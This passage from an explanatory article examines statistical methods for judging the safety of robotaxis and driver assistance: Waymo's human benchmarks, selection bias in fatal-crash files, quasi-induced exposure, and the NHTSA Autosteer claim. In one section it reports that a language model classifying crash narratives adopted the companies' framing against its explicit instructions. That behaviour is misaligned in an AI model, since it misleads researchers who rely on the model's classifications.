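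At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's rate is significantly lower than theirs at the 95 per cent level if it had one fatal crash, but not if it had two. Six is also probably an overestimate, because the human drivers used more fast roads than Waymo did. The conclusion is not yet reliable, since it depends on a single crash and on which roads the benchmark includes. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths alone.

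### From serious injuries to deaths

The company's headline result is for serious injuries because they are about ten times as common as deaths. By its benchmark, human drivers in the same places have about 21 crashes with a serious injury or a death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 58 such crashes would be expected over the distance the company's vehicles drove, and they had three. Chance can't explain a difference that large, and the exact interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 per cent.

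The same percentage can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in these crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, so luck is not a plausible explanation for Waymo's having none there. They would have had between three and four in Austin and about two in Atlanta, where a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

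The overall 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes applies to deaths only if a serious crash involving a Waymo is about as likely to kill someone as one involving a human driver. On the rates above, roughly one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal, so about six of the expected 58 would be fatal. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes had been fatal, the reduction would still have been 95 per cent for serious crashes, but only about half for fatal ones.

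There are reasons to expect deaths to fall by at least as much as injuries. Waymo points out that its system does not speed, drink or get distracted, and that it requires passengers to wear seat belts. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, though they add that it does not necessarily cause them all. But robotaxis still share the road with drunk drivers, and crashes like the one in San Francisco could happen even if the system made no mistakes. If a system prevents most of the crashes it could have caused but few of those that other drivers cause, the remaining crashes may be deadlier than average.

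Automated cars may also fail in ways that people do not. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, which could affect many cars at once. The Poisson calculation assumes that deaths are independent, so a record of separate crashes would not reveal the risk of such an attack.

### Making the driving comparable

Confounding by type of road can have a large effect. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on city streets, whether or not driver assistance is on. If drivers cover 90 per cent of their assisted miles on motorways, but only 40 per cent of their unassisted miles, the overall rates will be:

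- With assistance: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3 crashes per million miles
- Without assistance: (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 4) = 2.8 crashes per million miles

The system prevents no crashes, but the totals make it appear to prevent more than half of them. Comparing rates on each type of road separately corrects this, as does recalculating one of the totals using the other's mix of roads.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, made this kind of adjustment to Tesla's published crash rates in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2024). When he adjusted for road type and driver age, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving disappeared. His results cover crashes of all kinds, and he had little data. Tesla has also revised its past figures, and Goodall examined the changes in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). His 2024 adjustment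 shows that Tesla's raw rates are no evidence that Autopilot helps, though it does not prove that Autopilot is useless.

Waymo adjusts human crash rates before publishing a comparison with its own. Its method comes from a series of peer-reviewed papers by its own staff, including one by Kusano and colleagues (2025) that covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. Crash rates also vary within a city, so they divide the map into small cells and weight each cell's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent that go unreported.

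Correcting the human rate for unreported crashes raises Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes only from 74 to 82 per cent. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human rate of 3.77 with the correction and about 2.56 without it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the headline result does not depend on it.

Teoh and colleagues addressed the reporting problem by removing trivial crashes from the automated total rather than adding unreported ones to the human total. They read the narratives of 736 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower,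 with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, but their choices mostly work against Waymo. They counted every "maybe" as a crash that someone would have reported. The study's method and benchmark are independent of Waymo, but the company supplied the mileage and the narratives. The study also provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but at the human rate it would have been expected to have only about one, with a one-in-three chance of none.

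The two benchmarks can be compared city by city if one removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

| Human drivers in injury crashes, per million miles | Waymo's benchmark, without the correction | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Los Angeles | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Austin | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| San Francisco | 4.6 | 1.3 |

The figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles agree closely, even though they cover somewhat different years. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is more than three times as high. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice matches its driving better, but it also favours the company. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, whereas the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study give 76 per cent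 fewer. Both reductions are large, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how much the choice of benchmark can matter.

The speed of the road affects deaths more than the city does. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. People are much more likely to survive a collision at 25 mph than at 50. Excluding freeways from the benchmark removes only part of this difference, because a fifth of the remaining human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph.

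Crash rates are higher late at night, but neither Waymo nor IIHS could adjust for time of day because the public mileage estimates are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human drivers'. Waymo may drive more at night, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair to it, or its cars may do relatively worse in the dark. Only mileage by hour would show which explanation is right.

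A robotaxi has no driver whose age can be adjusted for, but it still has to be compared with some group of human drivers. Critics ask why that group should include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing driving as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but warn that beating the average driver does not make a system "safe".

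Professional drivers would be a harder test. Waymo says that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers cover a wide enough range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made this comparison for crashes in general, using records of Uber drivers in San Francisco. The Uber drivers' crash rate was about the same as that of automated cars with a human supervisor, and lower than two research institutes' estimates for human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower rate than the Uber drivers, but the cars had driven only about a hundredth as many miles.

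Newer vehicles protect people better, and better vehicle design accounts for much of the fall in the American death rate from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Waymo's fleet is newer than the average American car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested how much this matters by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than all human-driven cars, and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, notes that this result rests on only two injury claims against Waymo. The age of the vehicles still seems to explain little of the difference.

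Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, almost half of the Waymos in driverless crashes had no occupants. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but it doesn't show how many injuries or deaths were prevented only because a seat was empty.

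### The limits of a clean record

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, set out a more general limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that a system has run for a distance T without failing, and that nobody had any idea of its failure rate beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the rate λ is then T × e^(−λT). The chance that the system survives a further distance T is the average of e^(−λT) over all these possible rates:

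∫ T e^(−λT) × e^(−λT) dλ = T / 2T = 1/2

A system with a clean record, then, has only an even chance of another one as long. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as flight controls, where engineers aim for a rate of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so no test of a single system could run long enough to support that figure. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the design, and they doubted that anyone could measure how much confidence it justifies.

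Human driving is a less demanding standard. At 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, and a large fleet can drive that many within months. Fleets may therefore be able to show that they are safer than people, but not that they are close to perfect. To show a death rate a hundredth of the human one, a fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death, which would take more than 130 years at 4 million miles a week.

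These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Jang argues that every release changes the risk suddenly, so Waymo's mid-2023 and mid-2024 systems are different risks to insure. If miles driven on earlier releases didn't count, a company would have to leave a release unchanged for 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Counting those miles in full would let it use years of safe driving as evidence that new software is safe.

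Jang proposes an approach between these extremes. His statistical model treats releases as related but not identical, so earlier experience informs the estimate for a new release without determining it. How much the miles driven on earlier releases should count depends on how much risk has varied between releases, which is hard for outsiders to measure when companies can keep the version number confidential.

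Waymo defends adding all its miles together. It says that researchers routinely do the same for automatic braking systems from different manufacturers, that splitting the data would make real effects harder to detect, and that it checks each release separately before putting it on the road. Its fleet has also grown so fast that much of the total comes from recent software, with roughly 100 million of the 271 million miles driven in the first half of 2026. Over those miles alone, human drivers would have had about 21 crashes with a serious injury or a death, which is enough for a meaningful comparison, but only one or two of those crashes would have been fatal.

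Teoh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the results have been consistent over time. Studies of the same programme found crash rates 64 per cent lower than human drivers' in 2017, 55 per cent lower in 2024 and 68 per cent lower in 2026, which suggests that its safety has held up as the software changed and the service spread. But a bad release that the company withdrew quickly would not show up in averages over years. If the whole fleet had used such a release for two weeks and driven no better than people do, it would have added about 8 million miles and fewer than two serious crashes to the record, and Waymo's headline reduction would have fallen from 95 per cent to about 92.

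## Comparing accidents with accidents when mileage is unknown

Most companies do not publish their mileage, so some researchers compare crashes with other crashes instead of calculating a crash rate. This can work, but the criteria for including crashes in the data can hide a real effect or create a false one.

### Files that contain only fatal crashes

The federal Fatality Analysis Reporting System includes only crashes in which someone died. Suppose a researcher uses it to find out whether seat belts work, and looks at cars that hit a tree with only the driver aboard. If 1,000 belted and 1,000 unbelted drivers hit trees, and a belt halves the risk of death from 20 to 10 per cent, the system will contain 100 belted drivers and 200 unbelted ones. All of them died, so the death rate in both groups is 100 per cent and belts seem to do nothing. The researcher can't conclude that belts work from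 the smaller number of belted deaths without knowing how many of the drivers who hit trees were wearing belts.

Crashes between two cars have a milder version of the problem. In this invented example, driver A's belt again halves the risk of death, and driver B dies in 10 per cent of crashes whatever A is wearing:

| | A belted | A unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A dies | 100 | 200 |
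| B dies | 100 | 100 |
| Both die | 10 | 20 |
| Crashes in the fatal file | 190 | 280 |
| A's death rate in the whole file | 53% | 71% |
| A's death rate in crashes that killed B | 10% | 20% |

In the whole file, the belt appears to cut A's risk by only about a quarter. The last row, which keeps only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died, gives the right answer. Levitt and Porter (2001) proposed this remedy in *Sample Selection In The Estimation Of Air Bag And Seat Belt Effectiveness*. A's belt does not affect B's survival, so belted and unbelted drivers are equally likely to pass this filter. The remedy also assumes that the crashes that killed B were about equally violent for both groups.

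With this filter, Levitt and Porter found seat belts more effective than earlier researchers had, and air bags less effective. The seat belt result fits the example, where using the whole file understates the benefit. The same error would also understate the benefit of air bags, so something else probably explains the higher earlier estimates. Levitt later applied the filter to child safety seats, as Jones and Ziebarth (2015) recount.

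The filter would work the same way for an automated system that protects only the people in its own car, such as by tightening their belts just before an impact. But it would leave few crashes to study. The Tesla crashes at Williston and Delray Beach each killed the Tesla's driver and nobody in the truck, so the filter would discard both.

A system that brakes before impact is a harder case because it also protects the other car. Suppose half of 1,000 crashes are violent, and that in these A dies 40 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while nobody dies in the rest. B then dies in 100 crashes, and A also dies in 40 of those. If A's car had a system that braked early enough to make half the violent crashes harmless, deaths would fall by half in both cars. But the file would then have 50 crashes in which B died, and A would have died in 20 of them. The rate would still be 40 per cent, so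 the filter would show no benefit.

This matters most in rear-end crashes. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) examined 2,273 of them in Texas and found that people in the struck vehicle were hurt more often than people in the striking one. Better braking in the striking car would therefore often help the people whose deaths the filter relies on. If the system avoids the crash, neither car will appear in the file.

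### Using the cars that got hit as a measure of traffic

Levitt and Porter's filter concerns who survives a crash, but a researcher who wants to know who causes crashes needs a substitute for mileage. The US Federal Highway Administration's guide to such substitutes, *Indirect Methods to Account for Exposure in Highway Safety Studies* (1996), recommends them where exposure data are "unavailable, unreliable, or undefinable". One of its examples is older drivers turning left at a particular junction, since nobody records how many drivers of each age pass through.

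Researchers developed one substitute for mileage data, quasi-induced exposure, in the late 1960s. It treats the blameless drivers in two-vehicle crashes as a random sample of the traffic. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* describes them as having had the "misfortune" to be in the wrong place at the wrong time. If delivery vans make up 10 per cent of the vehicles that careless drivers run into, they probably make up about 10 per cent of the traffic.

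*The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* gives the usual formula. For each group of drivers i, D1 is the number at fault and D2 the number not at fault:

Involvement ratio = (D1ᵢ / all D1) ÷ (D2ᵢ / all D2)

If vans are 15 per cent of the vehicles at fault and 10 per cent of those not at fault, their ratio is 1.5. The ratio for all other vehicles is 85/90, or 0.94, so vans cause crashes at about 1.6 times the rate of other vehicles. The calculation doesn't require mileage, but it is valid only if fault is assigned correctly and each group gets hit in proportion to how much it drives.

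Abrupt braking by an automated car would violate that second assumption. Suppose a fleet of automated cars hits other vehicles 10 times in a million miles and is hit 10 times. The ratio of striking to struck is 1. Then a software change makes the cars brake sharply for shadows, and drivers behind run into them 20 times in the next million miles. The cars still hit other vehicles 10 times, so the ratio falls to 0.5. By this measure they appear twice as safe, although total crashes have risen from 20 to 30.

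There is some reason to worry about this. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 12 early accidents and found the automated car at fault in only one. In most of the others, the human driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. An unpredictable car may get hit more often per mile even when it isn't legally at fault. The error could also go the other way if an automated car is unusually good at avoiding careless drivers.

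One of several ways to check the assumption is to test whether the kind of vehicle that gets hit depends on the kind of driver who hits it, a method set out in *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data*. This test would not reveal that a car brakes abruptly, because every kind of driver would hit that car more often.

A more promising check compares blameless drivers in two-vehicle crashes with those in larger crashes, on the theory that a third vehicle's involvement is closer to chance. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* made this comparison using 90,467 two-vehicle and 9,295 three-vehicle crashes. Recent studies also leave out the first blameless driver in the larger crashes, according to *Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure*. A car that brakes abruptly should be the first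 vehicle hit more often than a later one, so this comparison could detect the bias, given enough pile-ups involving automated cars.

*Limits of the quasi-induced exposure method*, by Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues, compares the method with a more conventional design, using data on 10,748 French drivers tested for alcohol and cannabis after fatal crashes. Under both methods, drivers who had used either had a higher risk. This is some evidence that quasi-induced exposure can find the direction of a large effect, but weaker evidence that it can measure the size.

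### How often automated cars hit the car in front

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied quasi-induced exposure to the crashes that companies report to NHTSA. Because the method needs no mileage data, Jang could include every company that files reports on automated driving systems. Jang started with 3,773 filings and removed duplicates, crashes in car parks, crashes in which the system was not driving, and some other filings, which left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026.

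For human drivers, Jang used the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of crashes reported to the police. The sample ends in 2024, so Jang could compare only 828 of the 2,450 incidents by year. The main results use those of the 828 that involved driverless cars.

In rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a deployed airbag or a tow, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human ratio is 1, since every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one who strikes and one who is struck. The ratio for automated cars stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 when Jang changed the definition of a serious crash. Excluding Waymo, the dominant operator, gave a ratio of 0.143 but widened the interval to 0 to 0.45.

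Jang considers whether abrupt braking explains the low ratio and sees no sign of it in the data. Automated cars were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars in the same position. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car that has just braked hard may well still be moving when the driver behind hits it, and the automated cars were moving more often than the human-driven ones.

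The size of the effect is a better argument. If automated cars ran into others as often per mile as people do, human drivers would have to hit them about eight times as often as they hit each other to produce a ratio of 0.121. If abrupt braking doubled how often automated cars got hit, the true ratio would be about 0.24, still far below 1. Some older evidence also suggests that abrupt braking explains only some of these collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 16 rear-end collisions, two of them simulated, and in all but one the other vehicle hit the Waymo. In eight of these, the Waymo had been stationary or slowing gradually for traffic or a signal.

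Another dataset allows a rough check. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) counted 252 rear-end crashes in which a human-driven car hit one fitted with an automated driving system, and 67 in which the equipped car hit the human-driven one. The system was driving in 64 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second, or roughly 161 and 19 crashes. The ratio of 19 to 161 is 0.12, almost the same as Jang's, although the two datasets overlap.

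When a person was driving the same equipped cars, the crash ratio was about 0.53, well below the 1 expected of ordinary drivers. The people driving may have been unusually careful test drivers, or companies may have reported minor bumps from behind that the police would never record. Operators may also have taken over just before their car hit something, so that the crash was counted as human-driven. So automation may not account for the whole difference between 0.12 and 1.

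Even if an autonomous system never hit the car in front, that alone would prevent few deaths. Rear-end crashes are the most common type among human drivers, but the Waymo data paper puts them at only about 5 per cent of deaths in collisions.

### A larger share can mean fewer crashes

Researchers can also compare the mix of crash types, by asking what share of automated cars' crashes are of each kind and what share of human drivers' crashes are. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that 59 per cent of crashes in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions, compared with 40 per cent when a person was driving. It called this a difference in crash "frequencies", but the two percentages are compatible with very different frequencies. These invented counts all assume the same mileage:

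| | Rear-end crashes | Other crashes | Total | Rear-end share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Automated, if safer | 40 | 28 | 68 | 59% |
| Automated, if more dangerous | 86 | 60 | 146 | 59% |

In the second row, the automated car has no more rear-end crashes than a human driver and about half as many of every other kind. In the third, it has more than twice as many rear-end crashes and no fewer of any other kind. The share of crashes that are rear-end is not enough to tell these cases apart, or to tell whether a mile in the automated car is safer or more dangerous than a mile with a human driver.

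*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analysed more than 2,500 of NHTSA's reports on driver assistance and automated driving, and found a crash "hotspot" between 2 pm and 7 pm. Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather. But a lot of driving happens on clear afternoons, so these counts are no evidence that automated cars have difficulty in those conditions.

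### Fewer left-turn and single-vehicle crashes

Jang states that comparing crash mixes does not give crash rates. Two differences in the mix held up under every definition Jang tried. Single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road into a pole, made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. The same was true of "turn-across-path" crashes, in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically left in front of oncoming traffic, at between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share.

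Studies with mileage data show a similar pattern. Jang notes that Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and a significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes with injuries. These are reductions in crash rates, so the smaller shares probably reflect fewer such crashes per mile, at least for Waymo.

Jang used a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each crash by type from the company's narrative. Its answers matched the fields that companies fill in separately only 74 per cent of the time. This does not undermine the result for single-vehicle crashes, because the model found all 59 that those fields identified. It also wrongly added a few others, so the true share is probably even lower.

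The left-turn result is less secure because the fields record where the vehicles touched but not which way they were heading. Jang calculated an upper limit by counting every collision between vehicles in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. The automated share was still 0.57 to 0.76 times the human one. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive, the upper limit rose to 1.24. With that reweighting, the evidence for a reduction depends on the model having read the narratives correctly.

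### Four ways to misread the federal files

Jang also found several features of NHTSA's data that could mislead anyone who uses them, with or without mileage.

When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered "Remote". In the years Jang compared, 455 of the 456 crashes listed under "None" are Waymo's, so a researcher who selects only that category may present a study of one company as a study of driverless cars. Including "Remote" raises the total to 576, but a remote operator may have been steering some of the added cars.

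Towing is a poor measure of damage because fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Across all the years, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. One would expect the opposite, since automated cars mostly get hit while standing still. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents seemed to have 10.3 times the human share and same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing accidents qualified as serious and sideswipes fell to 0.34 times the human share.

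Empty cars make crashes look milder, as Teoh and colleagues recognised. NHTSA has no field for the number of occupants, but one possible answer to its seat-belt question is that there was no passenger. Jang used that answer to separate empty cars from occupied ones. Among the crashes Jang compared for injuries, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the automated ones and 66 per cent of the human ones. When the automated car had someone inside, somebody was hurt in 44 per cent, so empty seats account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This correction is rough, because it rests on 80 occupied cars, and because a robotaxi with a passenger may take different routes from one returning to base.

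The narratives have a subtler problem, because the companies write them. Jang instructed the language model to use only the points of contact to decide which vehicle struck the other, and to ignore any suggestion of blame. Yet in 26 crashes where the separate contact fields showed the automated car as the striking vehicle, the model's classification matched in only seven, because it had adopted the companies' framing. Using the model's classifications would have lowered the share of crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle from 10.7 to 4.1 per cent. Jang instead calculated the ratio of 0.121 from the contact fields. Companies fill in those fields too, but it is harder to slant a record of which bumper was damaged.

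The narratives are also incomplete. Jang asked the model to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, a question Teoh and colleagues answered by reading the reports themselves. In 46 per cent of the crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the model answered no and the narrative never mentioned the police. The same happened in 18 per cent of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed. The model also changed its answer in about 18 per cent of cases when Jang made irrelevant changes, such as renaming the operator.

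### Dawn, dusk and turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding used a matched case-control design, a method from medicine in which researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not, to see what else distinguishes them. In this study, both groups were crashes. Each "case" was one of 548 California crashes involving an automated driving system, and its "controls" were five crashes of human-driven cars. The controls happened at the same place, or a similar one within five miles, and on a similar day of the week and at a similar time of day.

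The study's best-known results are odds ratios of 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.98 for turning. The first means that, among the matched crashes, the odds that the car was automated were about five times as high at dawn or dusk as in other light. The abstract presents the ratios as how much more frequently automated cars have accidents in those conditions. But the model cannot show which kind of car crashes more often, because Abdel-Aty and Ding fixed the number of human crashes at five for each automated one. The low odds ratios in the model show which circumstances were less typical of automated crashes than of human ones, so they do not establish the paper's conclusion that automated cars are safer in most situations.

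The dawn and dusk figure is also based on very few crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding report in the supplement that 2.55 per cent of the 548 automated crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk. The share was higher, at 4.89 per cent, among all of the roughly 35,000 human crashes in their files. The ratio of 5.25 appears only after matching and adjustment, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.55 to 10.79.

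Matching by time of day makes this result particularly fragile. If an automated car crashes at dusk, most of its controls should also be dusk crashes. The estimate then depends on the exceptions, such as crashes at the same hour in another season, or crashes that a police officer recorded as daylight but a company would have recorded as dusk. Low sun may well confuse cameras, as Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, but their figure is not good evidence of how large the effect is.

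Their result for deaths is another reason for caution. The model's odds ratio for a fatal crash is 0.097, with an interval of 0.057 to 0.164, yet the supplement's percentages imply that only one of the 548 automated crashes was fatal. One fatal crash cannot support so narrow an interval, and the other intervals may be too narrow as well.

The turning result need not contradict Jang's finding that automated cars have relatively few left-turn crashes, because the two studies classify crashes differently. Abdel-Aty and Ding go by what the car was doing before the crash, whereas Jang goes by how the vehicles collided. Abdel-Aty and Ding's turning category also includes right turns, and even cars that had stopped in a junction while waiting to turn. If an automated car hesitates before a right turn and the driver behind runs into it, Abdel-Aty and Ding would count a turning crash and Jang a rear-end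 one. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that automated cars are overcautious when turning, and that this leads to collisions with human drivers.

The samples differ too. Jang compared crashes of driverless cars across the country with a national sample of human drivers' crashes, and tried to exclude crashes too minor to involve the police. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared automated cars' crashes in California, many with a human supervisor at the wheel, with human drivers' crashes at similar places and times. Automated cars could therefore have a large share of crashes while turning and a small share of turn-across-path crashes. To learn whether automated cars are more likely than human drivers to crash on any given turn, researchers would also need to know how many turns each group had completed safely.

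## Software changes as before-and-after experiments

Comparing automated cars with human-driven ones always leaves some doubt about whether the two groups drove in similar conditions. Comparing the same cars before and after a software update removes much of that doubt. When a company updates its whole fleet overnight, the cars and their owners stay the same and only the software changes. The company usually picks the date, so the timing does not depend on how carefully any particular owner drives. This is probably the closest that cars on public roads come to a true natural experiment.

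A before-and-after comparison works only if researchers know the mileage before and after the update and nothing else that affects crashes changes at the same time. An update in November, for example, is followed by the darkest months of the year. If a release contains five changes, researchers can't tell which of them helped. Owners also have to keep making the same kinds of trips, and crashes have to be as likely to be recorded as before. If an update also helps cars detect their own crashes, more crashes may be recorded, and safer software could look more dangerous.

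Another problem is that companies tend to change their software after a run of accidents. Suppose a fleet averages four serious crashes a year but has eight one year through bad luck, and the company responds with an update that does nothing. The next year will probably bring about four crashes, and the update will seem to have halved them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

### Adding a comparison group

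A second group of cars that has not yet received the update helps with most of these problems. In this invented example, a company updates half its fleet in January and the rest in July:

| Crashes per million miles | July to December | January to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated in January | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Not yet updated | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.4 |

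The crash rate of the updated cars fell by 0.6, but the rate of the other cars also fell, by 0.2, perhaps because the weather was better. The estimated effect of the update is therefore a reduction of 0.4. This method is called difference in differences. It works only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the update, but they don't need to start out equal. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together in earlier months, although that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to.

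The order in which drivers get the update matters too. If the company updates volunteers first, it may be comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, and the two groups' driving could change in different ways. Choosing the order at random avoids this.

### The Autosteer claim

The best-known before-and-after claim about driver assistance concerns Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA defines Autopilot as Autosteer together with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. NHTSA wrote in January 2017, in the report that closed its investigation of the Williston crash, that Tesla's crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". It used crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Electrek gives the rates as 1.3 per million miles before installation and 0.8 after.

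Elon Musk posted the sentence on Twitter the same day, according to Fortune (2017). Buyers could pay to add Autopilot after they had the car, and a commentary in IoT World Today (2017) said this made the data "a perfect before-and-after comparison". It actually weakens the comparison, because some owners could choose when the "after" period began. Someone who buys Autopilot when they start a long motorway commute will probably have fewer crashes per mile afterwards, even if Autopilot does nothing.

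NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or the mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data-analysis firm in Maryland, requested them in February 2017, but NHTSA refused, saying their release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The firm sued, and the government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, after the court issued an opinion against NHTSA's position. The firm published its analysis in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

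NHTSA had counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. These figures do give a fall of 39 per cent, but much of the mileage was missing. Tesla had not supplied the mileage at which each car received Autosteer. It had supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, and for many cars one or both were blank. Nearly all of the 43,781 cars fall into four groups:

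| Readings around installation | Cars | Deployments before | Miles counted before | Deployments after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

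In the last two groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes but no miles before installation, which could only raise the "before" crash rate. Excluding those groups from both the before and after rates reduces the fall from 39 per cent to 11 per cent.

The remaining fall depends on the cars with a gap between their readings. They drove about 58 million miles in those gaps, and NHTSA counted none of those miles. Their crash rate rose by 60 per cent after installation if they drove all those miles before they received Autosteer, and fell by 77 per cent if they drove them all afterwards. This group therefore can't show whether Autosteer helped. Quality Control Systems found that the gaps were concentrated among cars with very few recorded miles before installation, so the omission probably inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate.

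Mileage was complete only for the 5,714 cars with identical readings. Their crash rate rose 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. That increase is based on 96 crashes, and its rough 95 per cent interval is 4 to 143 per cent. Quality Control Systems did not claim that Autosteer had made the cars more dangerous, and said it could not judge whether Tesla's data were trustworthy. In its own statistical model, cars that had driven further were, oddly, less likely to have crashed.

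The 59 per cent may also be too high, because NHTSA had asked only about cars that eventually had Autopilot. A car wrecked before it could receive the software never entered the data. Quality Control Systems noted that 83 of the 86 cars with an airbag deployment before installation were still being driven after it. If a third of the cars in such crashes had been scrapped, there would have been 48 crashes before installation instead of the 32 recorded, and the "before" rate would be about 1.14, close to the 1.21 recorded afterwards.

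Other errors bias the comparison in Autosteer's favour. Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, but some of the "before" miles were driven even earlier, without those features. The features may therefore account for some of the reduction in crashes attributed to Autosteer.

NHTSA's claim also looked doubtful even without the data. Its rates covered all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on, so drivers couldn't bias the result by using the system only on easy roads. But if drivers used Autosteer for a quarter of their miles, and those miles were as risky as the rest, preventing every crash on them would reduce the overall rate by only 25 per cent. Under the same assumption about risk, a 40 per cent reduction would require drivers to use Autosteer for at least 40 per cent of their miles, even if it prevented every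 crash while it was on.

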